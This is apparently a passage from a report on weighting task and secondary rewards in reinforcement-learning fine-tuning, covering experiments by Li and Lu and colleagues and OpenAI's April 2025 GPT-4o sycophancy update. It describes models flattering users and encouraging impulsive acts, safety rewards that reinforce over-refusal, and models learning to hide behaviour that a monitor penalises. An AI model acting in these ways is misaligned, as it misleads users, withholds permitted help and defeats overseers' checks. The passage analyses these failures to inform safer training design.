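| Before training | 14.0 / 14.0 | 7.6 / 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 / 48.1 | 63.4 / 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 / 2.6 | 22.0 / 4.1 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 secondary | 20.2 / 4.0 | 21.3 / 61.6 |
| Separate normalisation | 15.1 / 3.3 | 21.7 / 2.1 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 14.0 / 3.5 | 22.2 / 4.0 |
| Secondary reward only if correct | 45.3 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 63.2 |

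With equal weights and a reward for brevity, both models ended up writing nine-token guesses. Reducing the secondary weight to 0.1 prevented the secondary reward from taking over in one of the four cases. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the reward for negative answers, and the lower weights only delayed the takeover. Normalising the two rewards separately didn't help either, though that version gave them equal weight.

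The adaptive multiplier provides the most direct evidence about a decaying weight. It raised the weight on the secondary reward while fewer than half the answers earned that reward, and lowered the weight once more than half did. The weight then fell to zero within about 20 updates, and training continued on correctness alone. The models did not recover, and the smaller one still gave negative answers 99.9% of the time at the end of the 500 updates. Once a model has almost stopped producing other answers, the remaining reward has nothing better to reinforce. Removing a reward late in training may therefore leave the behaviour it taught in place.

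None of these secondary rewards concerned safety, but a safety reward that refusals easily satisfy can have the same structure. If no answer in a group earns the task reward and only the refusals are safe, GRPO reinforces refusal at full strength however small λ is. Decaying the caution weight may therefore not stop over-refusal on the questions that are hardest for the model.

The method in the last row, trust-anchored gating, gives the secondary reward only when the main one is satisfied. With its standard settings, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. The models' answers became 33% and 44% shorter, but the share of problems they solved fell by 3 to 5 percentage points. To choose the main reward, Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, on the theory that large changes are a sign of shortcuts.

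The order of the two rewards would matter a great deal for safety. If the task came first, an answer that failed the task would earn zero whether or not it was harmful, so the model would have no reason to fail safely. If safety came first, a harmful answer would earn nothing however useful it was, much as in OpenAI's safe-completions formula, which multiplies helpfulness by safety. But a safe refusal would still earn half the full reward, which might be enough to encourage over-refusal. Li and colleagues note that developers don't necessarily care most about the reward that changes a model least.

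### Letting an algorithm move the weights

Developers can also let an algorithm adjust the rewards in response to progress. The method from Lu and colleagues that multiplies the whole reward by a changing factor bases it on the hypervolume, a measure of how good a set of compromises is. With two objectives it is an area. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a clarity of 0.9 covers a rectangle of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If a later version reaches 0.85 on both, it adds a strip of 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425 that the first rectangle didn't cover. The next factor is

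0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume),

or about 0.56 here. If the new version adds nothing, the factor is 0.5.

The factor is the same for every answer, so GRPO's division by the spread should cancel it. The factor can make a difference with REINFORCE, but Lu and colleagues found changes of similar size with GRPO. Accuracy with GRPO rose from 83.2% to 85.0% when the weights favoured accuracy and fell to 82.5% when they were equal. If their version of GRPO used the standard division, these differences are probably chance variation between runs, and the gains with REINFORCE could be too.

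Another of their methods does change the balance between objectives. Let g₁ be the change to the model that objective 1 would make on its own, and G the sum of these changes over all objectives. The method multiplies the weight on objective 1 by

e^(c × (g₁ · G)),

where c controls the speed, and then rescales all the weights to add up to one. The product g₁ · G is large if the objective still has much to teach the model, or if learning it also helps with the others. On maths problems, the weight on short answers fell from one third to about 0.2, because the model learned brevity quickly, and the weight on accuracy kept rising. With GRPO, answers averaged 650 tokens, against at least 831 with fixed weights, and were as accurate.

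This rule could be dangerous for a safety term. Suppose the task and safety objectives pull the model in exactly opposite directions, with g₁ = 2 for the task and g₂ = −1 for safety. Then G is 1, and multiplying each g by G gives 2 and −1, so the task gains weight and safety loses it. The caution weight would decay fastest when the conflict was greatest, and the rule sets no floor on it. A safety term that the model had already learned to satisfy would also lose weight relative to a task the model was still learning, even if rare failures remained.

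Lu and colleagues' main tests don't concern safety. In one additional test, a model had to write database code that was correct and resistant to attack, and both methods found better compromises than fixed weights. This result for secure code doesn't show how the methods would work with a penalty for harmful behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward can also lose influence without anyone lowering its weight. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down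 ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary reward but 0.6 points higher on an existing secondary reward. The candid answer wins by 0.4 points. If developers add thumbs-up data that also favour flattery by 0.6 points, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although the weight on the primary reward hasn't changed. Testing each secondary reward without the other would not reveal the problem, because the candid answer wins in both tests.

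OpenAI did not publish the weights or say what the primary reward measured. It also did not report a training run without the thumbs-up data, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward. The incident is therefore good evidence that new rewards can upset a balance in a widely used product, but weak evidence about which reward caused the problem or whether normalisation played a part. OpenAI did not describe any deliberate decay of a caution weight.

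OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive results. User ratings were a poor check because the model had learned partly from such ratings, and users could favour the same flattery in training and in testing.

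OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also announced that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even when user tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

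Tests like these are most useful when developers keep them separate from the rewards, because penalising what a monitor flags can teach a model to hide the behaviour. A developer who changes a caution weight or adds another reward can run the same independent tests before and after to check whether the model's behaviour has changed as intended.
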